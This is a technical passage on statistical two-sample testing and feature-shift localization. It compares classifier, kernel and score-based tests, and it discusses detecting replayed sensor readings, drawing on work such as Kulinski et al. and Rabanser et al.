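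In simulations with 5,000 features and 75 points per sample, the two distributions had different means in 15 features. At a medium shift size, the sparse logistic test had a power of 0.972, compared with 0.420 for the Chen–Qin test, which adds up evidence from all features. But two older tests based on the largest single difference reached 0.940 and 0.965, so most of the gain over the Chen–Qin test came from designing the test for sparse shifts rather than from using a classifier.

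The new test had its clearest advantage when the researchers doubled every second feature, which made the variances unequal. Its power was 0.952, while no competitor exceeded 0.207. To save computing time, they ran one competitor in a version that does not rescale features by their variability, which probably contributed to its low power. The sparse logistic test took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for the slowest competitor.

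All these results concern differences in means. Das and colleagues proved that, for almost any two distributions, the coefficients of the best-fitting logistic regression are all zero if and only if the means are equal. This explains why logistic regression fails on the two replayed sensors, and why a sparse logistic test fails there too.

The regression coefficients can be sparse even when the shift in means is not. For normal data with a common covariance matrix Σ, the coefficients are Σ⁻¹ times the difference in means. If only one sensor has a nonzero coefficient, every sensor correlated with it also has a shifted mean. Separate tests might then flag dozens of sensors, while the regression needs only one to distinguish the samples.

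### Why kernel tests lose power

Kernel tests such as MMD make no assumption about the form of the difference between distributions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that the power of these tests falls polynomially as the number of features grows, when the comparison between dimensions is fair. Many researchers had believed, because of misconceptions, that the tests kept their power in high dimensions.

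A simulation can hide the fall in power if each added feature also adds signal. Suppose every feature's mean moves by 0.05 standard deviations. Ψ is then 0.5 with 100 features but 5 with 10,000, so the distributions become easier to tell apart as the dimension grows. A fair comparison keeps Ψ fixed as features are added. The table shows the power of Hotelling's test with known covariance in both designs, for 100 points per sample.

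| Features | Each feature moves by 0.05 | Total shift stays at Ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

A researcher who ran only the first design would conclude that adding dimensions increases power. Both designs are valid, since extra sensors sometimes carry extra evidence, but only the second measures how power changes when the added features are irrelevant.

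Reddi and colleagues also distinguish estimating a distance from testing whether it is zero. The error of an MMD estimate need not grow with the number of features, which can look reassuring. The trouble is that the true MMD may shrink. Users often set the width of a Gaussian kernel by the median heuristic, which takes the median distance between data points. With m the median squared distance, the kernel is

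k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/m)

For d independent features with variance 1, m is about 2d, and squared distances vary around it by only about √(2/d) of their size. That is 1.4% when d = 10,000, so nearly all pairs of points have a similarity close to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Over such a narrow range the kernel is almost a straight line in the squared distance, and MMD² reduces to

MMD² ≈ 2e⁻¹·‖difference in means‖²/m ≈ 0.37·Ψ²/d

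At Ψ = 0.5, this is about 0.0009 with 100 features and 0.000009 with 10,000. These values are so small that an estimate accurate to three decimal places can still be useless for deciding whether the true value is zero.

The approximation also depends only on the means. Changes in correlation affect MMD only through the slight curvature that the approximation omits. With this kernel width and many features, MMD is therefore close to a test of means. This may explain why it did no better than chance in Hu and Lin's simulation, where only correlations changed.

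Fast versions of MMD lose even more power. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, found that at a constant Ψ, the power of a version whose running time is proportional to n approaches one if n grows faster than d, whereas for Hotelling's test n only has to grow faster than √d. With the straight-line approximation, 10,000 features and Ψ = 0.5, the fast version needs about 8 million points per sample for a power of 0.8. It reduces computation per point by leaving out most pairs, which is worthwhile only when data are very easy to collect.

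### Reducing the dimension before testing

Compressing the data before testing can increase power, but only if the compressed data keep enough of the shift. Suppose a representation turns 10,000 features into 100 numbers and keeps the whole shift. Hotelling's test then needs roughly 300 points per sample instead of 2,800. A random projection onto 100 directions keeps on average only 1% of Ψ², so the test needs roughly 30,000 points.

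Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of compressing images, using handwritten digits (MNIST, 784 pixels) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10, 3,072 values). They changed the query set in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes to fool a classifier, and removing images from one class. Most of these changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They tested with 10 to 10,000 query images at a significance level of 0.05 and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

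Some of their tests used the raw pixels. Others reduced each image to 32 numbers using principal component analysis (which keeps the directions in which the data vary most), random projections, or an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it). A third group used the ten output probabilities of a label classifier, a network already trained on reference images to recognise the ten classes. The researchers applied either MMD or KS tests with a Bonferroni correction to each representation. Their C2ST trained an 18-layer network on half of the images and tested its accuracy on the rest. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

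| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests, raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS tests, principal components | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| KS tests, label classifier's outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD, raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| C2ST, accuracy | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

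With 100 images or fewer, the C2ST was the weakest method in the study. At 10 images, it trained on five query images and tested on the other five. The label classifier had already been trained on at least 40,000 labelled images, so all the query images were available for testing. Part of the C2ST's weakness came from its design, since Kübler and colleagues' automated version detected far more shifts at 50 images. The automated version still detected fewer shifts than KS tests on the label classifier's outputs.

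The table also fits the theory that kernel tests lose power as dimension grows. Compressing the images with an untrained autoencoder with random weights raised MMD's detection rate from 0.28 to 0.43 at 100 images. Reducing the images to principal components did not help the KS tests at 100 or 1,000 images and made them worse at 10,000. Principal components keep the directions in which images vary most, which are not necessarily the ones in which two samples differ.

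These averages depend on which shifts the researchers chose. Even with 10,000 images, KS tests on the label classifier's outputs detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, although they always detected strong noise. With 100 images, the tests detected shifts 64% of the time when every image was affected, but only 25% of the time when 10% were. If a simple shift in means affects a tenth of the points instead of all of them, Ψ falls to a tenth and detecting the shift takes a hundred times as much data.

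The C2ST also helped show what had changed. Rabanser and colleagues compared MNIST's original training and test sets, which should have the same distribution, and their tests detected a shift. Many of the images that the domain classifier found most distinctive were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. Comparing only the sixes, pixel by pixel, gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. They chose the digit after looking at the data, but correcting for all ten digits and 784 pixels still gives a p-value of about 0.000002.

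In 2026, Pullu and colleagues reproduced the benchmark's KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD on raw pixels. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.053 on average, depending on the method, and by up to 0.14 for random projections at particular sample sizes. They did not rerun the C2ST or the tests on a label classifier's outputs, so the reproduction supports the baseline results but does not test the comparison between those two methods.

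Their results show that projection can remove the signal of a shift. When all query images had Gaussian noise, the median p-value of the per-pixel KS tests was below 0.05 with 50 or more images. After random projection to 32 numbers, it was still 0.071 with 1,000 images. Each projected number mixes many pixels, which dilutes clear changes in individual pixels.

Detection rates also depended on the dataset. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every shift that combined image changes with missing classes on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. Against adversarial changes on CIFAR-10, both kinds of KS test detected nothing and MMD detected 7%. These changes are too small to alter the distribution of single pixels much.

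Any compression maps many different inputs to the same output, so some shifts disappear completely. Rabanser and colleagues expected this to be rare when nobody is trying to cause it, and they did not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks. If an attacker replays a plant sensor's old readings and the operator tests only the outputs of a model that ignores that sensor, the outputs are the same with and without the attack, so no amount of data will reveal the attack.

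## What it means for a feature to have shifted

An operator who knows that a shift has occurred usually wants to know which features shifted. Researchers have defined a shifted feature in at least five ways, and which features count as shifted can depend on the definition, even when p and q are known exactly.

### Five definitions

Write x_j for feature j, x_−j for all the other features and x_S for the features in a set S. Feature j has shifted if:

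1. Its marginal distribution has changed, so that q(x_j) ≠ p(x_j). Per-feature KS tests rely on this definition.
2. Its full conditional distribution, which is its distribution given all the other features, has changed. That is, q(x_j | x_−j) ≠ p(x_j | x_−j) for some values of x_−j. This is the definition Kulinski and colleagues use.
3. It belongs to the smallest set of features whose removal makes the distributions match, so that q(x_S) = p(x_S) for the set S that remains. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, use this definition. Hara et al. (2017), in *Consistent and Efficient Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection*, had used a looser one, in which the remaining features match and putting back any single removed feature ends the match.
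4. It belongs to the discriminating set of Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*. To find this set, take the largest group of features that has the same joint distribution under p and q and is independent of all other features under both. The discriminating set is everything else. Mitsuzawa and colleagues proved that there is always exactly one such set, and that it is empty only if p = q.
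5. The causal mechanism that produces it has changed, so that q(x_j | pa_j) ≠ p(x_j | pa_j), where pa_j stands for the direct causes of feature j. This comes from Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, and it requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects.

The second definition has a close connection to domain classifiers. For any feature j, the log density ratio splits into two parts:

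log[ q(x)/p(x) ] = log[ q(x_j | x_−j) / p(x_j | x_−j) ] + log[ q(x_−j) / p(x_−j) ]

The last term does not contain x_j. If the full conditional of feature j is unchanged, the first term is zero and the density ratio does not depend on x_j. The converse also holds when both densities are positive everywhere. The features with changed full conditionals are therefore exactly those that an ideal domain classifier needs. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) defines a feature as "strongly relevant" to a target if the two are dependent given all the other features. With the sample label as the target, this is the same as the second definition.

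Without the positivity condition, a distribution can shift while every full conditional stays the same. For example, if two columns hold the same temperature reading, each predicts the other perfectly both before and after a heatwave, so neither full conditional changes, although both marginals do.

The table applies the definitions to three cases. In the first, an attacker replays readings from one of three mutually dependent sensors. In the other two, x₁ and x₂ are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the mean of x₁ rises by 0.5. In one of these, the mean of x₂ stays the same, and in the other it rises by 0.45 because x₂ still responds to x₁ in the same way.

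| Definition | Sensor 1 of 3 replayed | x₁ rises alone | x₁ rises and x₂ follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ |
| Full conditional | all three | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ |
| Smallest removal | sensor 1 | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ |
| Discriminating set | all three | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₂ |
| Causal mechanism | sensor 1 | depends on the causal graph | x₁ |

### One replayed sensor among three

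Suppose the readings from all three sensors are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and pairwise correlation 0.9. Replaying sensor 1 still leaves every marginal unchanged, but it changes every full conditional. Before the attack, the best prediction of x₁ from the other two readings is 0.47(x₂ + x₃), and its error has a standard deviation of 0.38. After the attack, the other readings don't help to predict x₁, and the standard deviation of the error is 1. The best prediction of x₂ changes from 0.47(x₁ + x₃) to 0.9x₃, even though the attack didn't alter sensor 2, because x₁ no longer helps to predict x₂.

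All three sensors have shifted under the definition, but by different amounts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average of log(q/p) under q. Between the old and new conditionals, it averages about 4.8 for sensor 1 and 1.4 for each of the others. Ranking the sensors by size of change would therefore put sensor 1, the replayed sensor, first here.

All three sensors are also in the discriminating set, because each depended on the others before the attack. A fourth sensor that was unchanged and independent of these three would not be in the set.

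The smallest-removal definition is the only statistical one that singles out sensor 1. Removing sensor 1 leaves sensors 2 and 3, whose joint distribution is the same as before the shift. Removing only sensor 2 or only sensor 3 leaves a pair that is no longer correlated.

But adding a third sensor identifies the compromised one only if we assume that a single sensor was compromised. Removing both sensor 2 and sensor 3 also leaves a match, since sensor 1 on its own has its usual distribution, and putting either one back ends the match. Both {1} and {2, 3} therefore satisfy the condition of Hara et al. The true set could be {2, 3}, because an attacker who replays sensors 2 and 3 together, from the same stretch of an old recording, preserves their correlation with each other and produces exactly the same q.

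Barrabés and colleagues explicitly state one such assumption, that intact features outnumber corrupted ones. If an attacker replays three of five mutually dependent sensors together, the smallest set whose removal eliminates the shift is the two intact sensors. The assumption also fails in the earlier example with two sensors, where removing either one works equally well.

Mitsuzawa and colleagues object to the condition of Hara et al. with another two-feature example, in which the features are independent under p and dependent under q, with the same marginals. The condition accepts {1} and {2} as separate answers but rejects {1, 2}, because after removing both features, one can be put back and the distributions still match. Mitsuzawa and colleagues consider this wrong, since the difference lies in the relation between the two features. Their argument is good if the aim is to describe the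 difference. It is weaker for an operator who has reason to believe that one device is faulty, because the answer "both" is a correct description but doesn't help the operator choose which device to replace.

### A shifted mean in two correlated features

In the second case, only the mean of x₁ moves. Let Σ be the covariance matrix and δ = (0.5, 0) the difference in means. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the quadratic terms in the log densities cancel, which leaves

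log[ q(x)/p(x) ] = δᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The gradient of this with respect to x is Σ⁻¹δ, the same at every point. With correlation 0.9, the inverse covariance matrix has the entries

Σ⁻¹ = 1/(1 − 0.9²) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1] ≈ [5.26, −4.74; −4.74, 5.26]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying by δ takes half of the first column, so the gradient is (2.63, −2.37). Judged by the density ratio, the untouched feature looks 90% as changed as the one that moved.

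The reason is easier to see after factoring the gradient out:

log[ q(x)/p(x) ] ≈ 2.63·(x₁ − 0.9·x₂) − 0.66

The term 0.9·x₂ is the best prediction of x₁ from x₂ under p, so an ideal classifier checks whether x₁ is higher than this prediction. The prediction error has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so a shift of 0.5 is much easier to detect against it than against the full spread of x₁. The best possible accuracy is 59.9% with x₁ alone, 50% with x₂ alone and 71.7% with both.

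Both full conditionals have also shifted. For a given x₂, the average of x₁ has risen by 0.5, and for a given x₁, the average of x₂ has fallen by 0.45, even though the marginal distribution of x₂ is unchanged.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label, but it improves predictions by removing noise from a feature that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the optimal classifier for this example with general standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weight of the untouched feature, relative to that of the moved one, is

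−c·s₁/s₂

This ratio depends on the units. If x₂ were in a unit three times as large, its standard deviation would be 1/3 and its weight would be −7.1, much larger in magnitude than the 2.63 of the feature that moved. Standardizing both features prevents this, but the ratio is then still −c. With more than two features, the relative weight of an untouched feature is the negative of its coefficient in a linear regression of the moved feature on all the others.

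*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model still uses age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient. A researcher comparing patients with healthy people could look at the model's weights and wrongly conclude that the two groups differ in age.

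Wilming and colleagues also describe a correction that multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix. Here that gives ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ = (0.5, 0), so the untouched feature gets exactly zero. However, δ is the difference in means, which the user could have computed without a classifier. For a replayed sensor the difference in means is zero, so the corrected weight is zero too.

### Changes in causal mechanisms

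The third case reverses the second. The means now move by 0.5 and 0.45, and the gradient is

Σ⁻¹·(0.5, 0.45) = (0.5, 0)

Both marginals have changed, but only x₁ has a changed full conditional. The distribution of x₂ given x₁ is unchanged. *Analysis of Drifting Features* calls a feature like x₂ weakly relevant, because it helps tell the samples apart only if x₁ is missing.

Budhathoki and colleagues' definition explains why full conditionals single out the source of the shift in this case and not in the previous one. If no hidden factor affects two or more features, the joint density is the product of the mechanisms p(x_j | pa_j). Unchanged mechanisms cancel in the density ratio, so

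log[ q(x)/p(x) ] = Σ over changed mechanisms k of log[ q(x_k | pa_k) / p(x_k | pa_k) ]

Only the features with changed mechanisms and their direct causes appear on the right, and no other feature can have a changed full conditional. In the third case, x₁ causes x₂ and has no causes among the features, so x₁ appears alone. In the second case, if x₂ causes x₁, the mechanism of x₁ has changed, and x₂ appears as a direct cause of x₁.

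Budhathoki and colleagues say that Kulinski and colleagues' tests do not show why a distribution changed, because the tests condition on all the other features rather than on the direct causes.

A change in the correlation between two features is no more reliable a guide to the cause. Bystrova and Devijver (2026), in *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting*, consider a feature y = a·x + b·z + noise, in which only b changes. If x, z and the noise all have variance 1 and a = 1, raising b from 1 to 3 lowers the correlation between x and y from 0.58 to 0.30, although the effect of x on y does not change.

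### What the causal graph decides

Under the causal definition, which features have shifted depends on the causal graph as well as on p and q. Budhathoki and colleagues showed that the KL divergence from p to q is the sum of the contributions from each feature's mechanism. When x₁ rises alone, the divergence is 0.66. If x₂ causes x₁, the mechanism of x₁ contributes all of it. If x₁ causes x₂, the mechanism of x₁ contributes 0.125 and that of x₂ contributes 0.53, because the average of x₂ for a given x₁ has fallen. An analyst who assumes that x₁ causes x₂ when the reverse is true would therefore attribute 81% of the divergence to x₂, which did not change.

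One way to choose the arrow's direction is to prefer the graph with fewer changed mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that this works for two features if exactly one mechanism changed, there is no hidden common cause and no effects cancel out. When x₁ rises alone, the preferred graph is the one in which x₂ causes x₁. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only one mechanism changed. If x₁ causes x₂ and someone raised x₁ by 0.5 while recalibrating x₂ downwards by 0.45, the samples would look exactly the same.

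Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to the 1994 US census, comparing the incomes of men and women in 30,718 records. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and income, and from occupation to income. They used statistical tests to find which features to connect but chose the directions from knowledge of the subject. They found that incomes differed mainly because men and women with the same education had different distributions of occupations. This conclusion depends on the chosen directions and on the assumption that no omitted factor influences two of the three features.

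Sensors usually violate that assumption. Kulinski and colleagues assume that sensors do not affect each other, so their readings agree only because they respond to the same machine. If the data do not include the machine's state, they contain none of a sensor's direct causes, and testing the sensor's mechanism reduces to testing its marginal distribution. That test does not detect a replayed sensor. We can list sensor 1 in the table under the causal definition only because we know what the attack was.

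*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden common causes in general. Suppose x causes y, a hidden factor affects both, and only the mechanism of x changes. The distribution of y given x can still change, because the same value of x now goes with different values of the hidden factor. Tests of conditional independence then cannot determine whether the mechanism of y also changed.

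Other features of the data can sometimes show that a variable's mechanism has changed. Let x and y be yes-or-no variables, and suppose the distribution of the hidden factors has not changed. If the mechanism of y has not changed either, each state of the hidden factors produces the same value of y whenever x = 1, in both the reference and the query data. The share of reference points with x = 1 and y = 0 and the share of query points with x = 1 and y = 1 therefore add up to at most 100%. If both shares are 70%, they add up to 140%, so the mechanism of y must have changed. If the sum is 100% or less, this check is inconclusive.

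An incorrect graph can make the list of shifted features too long or too short. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, the mechanisms of two features, W and X, have changed. If the graph lacks some of the true connections, the analyst has to attribute the shift to a third feature as well, while with too many connections, a change in W alone can account for the whole shift.

Ranking features by the size of their marginal shift requires no graph, but the feature with the largest shift may be far from the source. Rahman and colleagues simulated systems of ten features in which shifts accumulated along the causal arrows. In about 60% of runs, some feature with an unchanged mechanism had a larger marginal shift than one whose mechanism had changed. They designed the simulation to produce this problem, so the figure is not an estimate of how common it is in practice.

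### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Smallest removal suits data repair because it keeps as many columns as possible. Barrabés and colleagues define repair as replacing the values of the corrupted features so that the distributions match, without changing the other features. Matching distributions do not guarantee correct values. If one of two sensors is replaying the previous day's readings, a user might discard the working sensor and reconstruct its values from the replayed ones. The repaired data would have exactly the usual distribution but would describe the previous day.

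Repair also assumes that the shift is an error. When x₁ rises and x₂ follows, the smallest set of features whose removal eliminates the shift includes both. If x₁ is a temperature that really rose, replacing both columns with ordinary values would erase a true event. Barrabés and colleagues acknowledge in *Feature Shift Localization Network* that if every feature has shifted, we cannot tell from the data whether the cause is a fault or a natural difference between the samples.

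For detecting attacks, full conditionals have an advantage over marginals. If an attacker alters only sensor 1, the other sensors keep their joint distribution, and

q(x) = q(x₁ | x_−1) · p(x_−1)

So if p and q differ at all, the full conditional of sensor 1 must have changed. The list of sensors with changed full conditionals always includes the attacked one, though it may include many that were not attacked. Smallest removal can shorten the list if the operator assumes that most sensors were not attacked. Neither definition helps against an attacker who knows p and can read all the other sensors in real time, because the attacker could draw fake readings from p(x₁ | x_−1), which makes q equal to p. Kulinski and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers see only the sensors they control.

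The right choice for scientific description is more disputed. Wilming et al. and Haufe et al. hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which in a two-sample problem means that its marginal distribution must have changed. This criterion correctly excludes age in the blood pressure example, but it would also exclude two genes that are each as active in patients as in healthy people but no longer vary together. The discriminating set includes such a pair, but it also includes every unchanged feature correlated with a changed one, which could be thousands in genetic data. A researcher can separately report the features whose own distributions differ and those involved only through their relations with others.

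Neither list shows what caused the difference. To find the cause, a researcher needs a causal graph, and Budhathoki and colleagues note that even ideal methods for learning one from observational data generally leave some edges undirected unless they make further assumptions. Some of the missing directions can come from subject knowledge or from a randomized experiment that changes one feature and records which others change.

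## Kulinski et al.: testing each feature given all the others

Kulinski and colleagues built a separate test for each feature's distribution given all the other features. They fitted density models to the two samples instead of training a domain classifier, but the quantity their preferred statistic measures could also be computed from an ideal domain classifier.

### The attack and the hypotheses

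Because Kulinski and colleagues assume that attackers see only the sensors they control, the best disguise is to imitate the usual distribution of those sensors. If A is the set of attacked sensors, the query distribution becomes

q(x) = p(x_A) · p(x_−A)

where x_−A stands for the readings of all other sensors. Sensors within A still agree with each other, because the attacker recorded them together. The experiments imitate this by shuffling the attacked columns of the query sample.

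The difficulty of detecting the attack depends on the mutual information between x_A and x_−A, which is the average of log[p(x)/q(x)] under p. If it is zero, the attacked sensors were independent of the others and the attack changes nothing. For one attacked sensor and normally distributed readings,

mutual information = −½·log(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the sensor's variance that the other sensors can predict. Kulinski and colleagues used values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, which correspond to an R² of about 33%, 18%, 10% and 2%. These are hard problems. Two sensors with correlation 0.9 have an R² of 81% and a mutual information of 0.83.

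For each feature j, the null hypothesis is

q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j) for every x_−j

The test statistic estimates the expected conditional distance,

γ_j = E[ φ( p(x_j | x_−j), q(x_j | x_−j) ) ]

where φ measures the difference between two distributions of a single feature, and the average runs over values of x_−j. In the experiments, Kulinski and colleagues averaged over 30 points from each sample. The user still has to choose φ and a way to estimate the conditional distributions.

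### Estimating the conditional distributions

One method estimates the distribution of x_j near a given x_−j without fitting a model. It finds the k reference points whose other features are closest to x_−j and lists their values of x_j, does the same with the query sample, and computes the KS statistic between the two lists. With 25 sensors, however, a neighbour has to be close in 24 features at once. Even the nearest points may be far away, in which case the lists mix values of x_j from quite different conditions.

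The other way is to fit a density model to each sample. For a multivariate normal model, a formula gives every conditional distribution. Kulinski and colleagues compared these conditionals by drawing 1,000 values from each and computing the KS statistic. Deep density models, such as normalizing flows (neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one), give the joint density but no easy formula for the conditionals. The user can approximate the conditional for x_j by computing the joint density on a grid of x_j values and rescaling the results, but with 100 grid values and 25 features this takes 2,500 evaluations of each model per data point.

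### The score statistic

The score function of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the data point. To see how it relates to the conditionals, split the log density into two parts:

log p(x) = log p(x_j | x_−j) + log p(x_−j)

The last term does not contain x_j, so its derivative with respect to x_j is zero. This leaves

∂/∂x_j log p(x) = ∂/∂x_j log p(x_j | x_−j)

The left side is component j of the joint score, and the right side is the score of feature j's full conditional. The gradient of the joint log density therefore contains the scores of all d full conditionals. For a neural network, computing this gradient takes one forward pass for log p(x) and one backward pass, without computing any conditional density.

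Kulinski and colleagues take φ to be the squared difference between the two scores, so the statistic for feature j is

γ_j = E[ ( ∂/∂x_j log q(x) − ∂/∂x_j log p(x) )² ]

averaged over points from both samples. In the worked examples below, γ_j is the average under p plus the average under q. Adding up γ_j over all features then gives the Fisher divergence between p and q. If the densities are positive everywhere, γ_j is zero only if feature j's full conditional is unchanged.

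The score of a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), so computing the statistic requires only the two means and the two inverse covariance matrices. For three sensors with pairwise correlations of 0.9, replaying sensor 1 gives that sensor the largest statistic, with γ₁ ≈ 78.5 and γ₂ = γ₃ ≈ 20.7.

The score-based statistic can miss a change in the relative sizes of well-separated clusters. Suppose a feature has two clusters of values, around −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the share of points in the left cluster rises from 50% to 80%, the total variation distance is 0.3 and an ideal classifier is right 65% of the time. But the slope of log p hardly changes except midway between the clusters, where there are almost no data, so the statistic is below 0.0001, too small to detect in practice.

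### The link to domain classifiers

With balanced samples, the logit of an ideal domain classifier is log[q(x)/p(x)]. Its gradient with respect to the data point is

∇ logit f*(x) = ∇ log q(x) − ∇ log p(x)

which is the difference between the two score functions. Subtracting in the other order only reverses the sign, and squaring removes it. So γ_j is the average squared slope of the ideal classifier's logit along feature j. Unequal sample sizes add a constant to the logit and leave the slope as it is.

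This suggests a shortcut: train one classifier and differentiate its logit instead of fitting two density models. The shortcut can fail even if the classifier predicts well. In *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) studied it for image generators, using the gradient of a classifier that separates real from generated images to correct the generator's score. They proved that the correction can make the generator arbitrarily bad even when the classifier's cross-entropy loss is very low.

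This is because cross-entropy depends on the logit's values, not its slope. Suppose p = q, so the ideal logit is zero everywhere, and a trained classifier outputs the logit 0.01·sin(1000x). Its probabilities are within 0.0025 of the correct value, 0.5. But the logit's slope reaches 10, and the average squared slope is about 50 instead of zero.

Overfitting produces the same problem in practice. If a reference point and a query point lie close together and the classifier labels each correctly with near certainty, its logit has to rise steeply between them. Verine and colleagues proved that, for a single feature, the expected squared error of an overfitted classifier's gradient grows in proportion to the number of training points and is largest when the two distributions overlap heavily. Distributions overlap this way when the shift is small, which is also when a two-sample test has difficulty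 detecting it.

Their remedy is to train the classifier on a loss that includes the gradient. Fitting density models does not by itself solve the problem, since a flexible model trained for high likelihood can also estimate the density well but its slope poorly. The multivariate normal model largely avoids this because its score is linear in the data, but it depends only on means and covariances. If x₂ is the square of a mean-zero, normally distributed x₁ plus noise, the two are uncorrelated, so replaying either sensor does not change the fitted normal distribution.

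### Detection, then localization

Estimates of γ_j are positive even when p = q, because two models fitted to different samples are never identical. Kulinski and colleagues therefore set the thresholds by bootstrapping (resampling the data with replacement).

1. Pool the two samples and draw two new samples from the pool.
2. Fit a density model to each new sample and compute the statistic for every feature.
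3. Repeat this B times. The threshold for feature j is the value that only a share α/d of its B statistics exceed.
4. Raise an alarm if the actual statistic of any feature is above that feature's threshold.
5. If there is an alarm, report the k features with the largest statistics.

Steps 1 to 4 are the detection stage, and the division by d is a Bonferroni correction. Step 5 is the localization stage. The user chooses k beforehand, for example as the number of sensors a technician has time to inspect.

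Refitting takes little compute for normal distributions. For deep models, Kulinski and colleagues suggest updating an existing model for one or two rounds of training on each resample. With 25 features, α/d is 0.002, and 50 resamples are too few to estimate such an extreme threshold, because a feature exceeds even the largest of 50 values by chance about 2% of the time.

### Results on simulated sensors

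The simulations used 25 sensors and four patterns of dependence: a cycle, a grid, a random graph that connects each pair of sensors with probability 0.1, and a complete graph, in which all sensors depend on each other directly. Each sensor's readings had a U-shaped distribution, which a normal model fits badly. But the dependence between sensors came from an underlying normal distribution, so a normal model could capture most of it.

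In the main experiment, half of the 600 trials per setting contained an attack on one randomly chosen sensor. Precision is the share of alarms that correctly identified the attacked sensor, and recall is the share of attacks for which the method raised an alarm and correctly identified the sensor. The table gives precision / recall, averaged over the four graphs.

| Mutual information | KS, one feature at a time | KS, nearest neighbours | KS, normal models | Score statistic |
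|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.87 / 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.13 |
| Seconds per test | 0.200 | 2.246 | 1.408 | 0.044 |

With the same normal models, the score statistic was slightly more accurate than the KS statistic and 32 times faster. The speed is the more important advantage for a system that repeats the test every few seconds.

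At a mutual information of 0.01, nearest neighbours have the highest recall in the row, 0.36. But in an easier experiment, where the user already knew which sensor to test, Kulinski and colleagues measured a recall of only 0.02 for nearest neighbours, compared with 0.20 for the score statistic. These results are hard to reconcile, so the 0.36 is weak evidence that nearest neighbours do better when dependence is low.

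### Several attacked sensors

With three attacked sensors, k = 3 and a mutual information of 0.2, the score statistic detected attacks with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.91 to 0.94 on every graph. It was less accurate at identifying which sensors were attacked. Precision and recall for individual sensors were 0.71 and 0.78 on the complete graph, 0.74 and 0.81 on the cycle and the grid, and 0.44 and 0.50 on the random graph. A sensor picked at random from the 25 would have a 12% chance of being one of the three attacked.

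The random graph may be harder because some sensors have no connections. Each sensor has a 0.9²⁴, or 8%, chance of having none, so about two of the 25 are independent of all the others. Replaying one of these doesn't change the joint distribution, so no test can detect it.

Localization also became less accurate as the number of attacked sensors grew, because fewer unaltered sensors remained whose readings were inconsistent with the replayed ones. On the complete graph, precision fell from 0.75 with two attacked sensors to 0.58 with five, and recall fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

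Another experiment used a stream of 10,000 readings, and the attack began after the first 8,000. The method compared a fixed reference sample with a sliding window of recent readings, which moved forward 50 readings at a time. The table shows the results on the complete graph with three attacked sensors.

| Readings in window | Detection, precision / recall | Localization, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
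| 200 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.29 / 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.52 |
| 600 | 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.66 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.76 |

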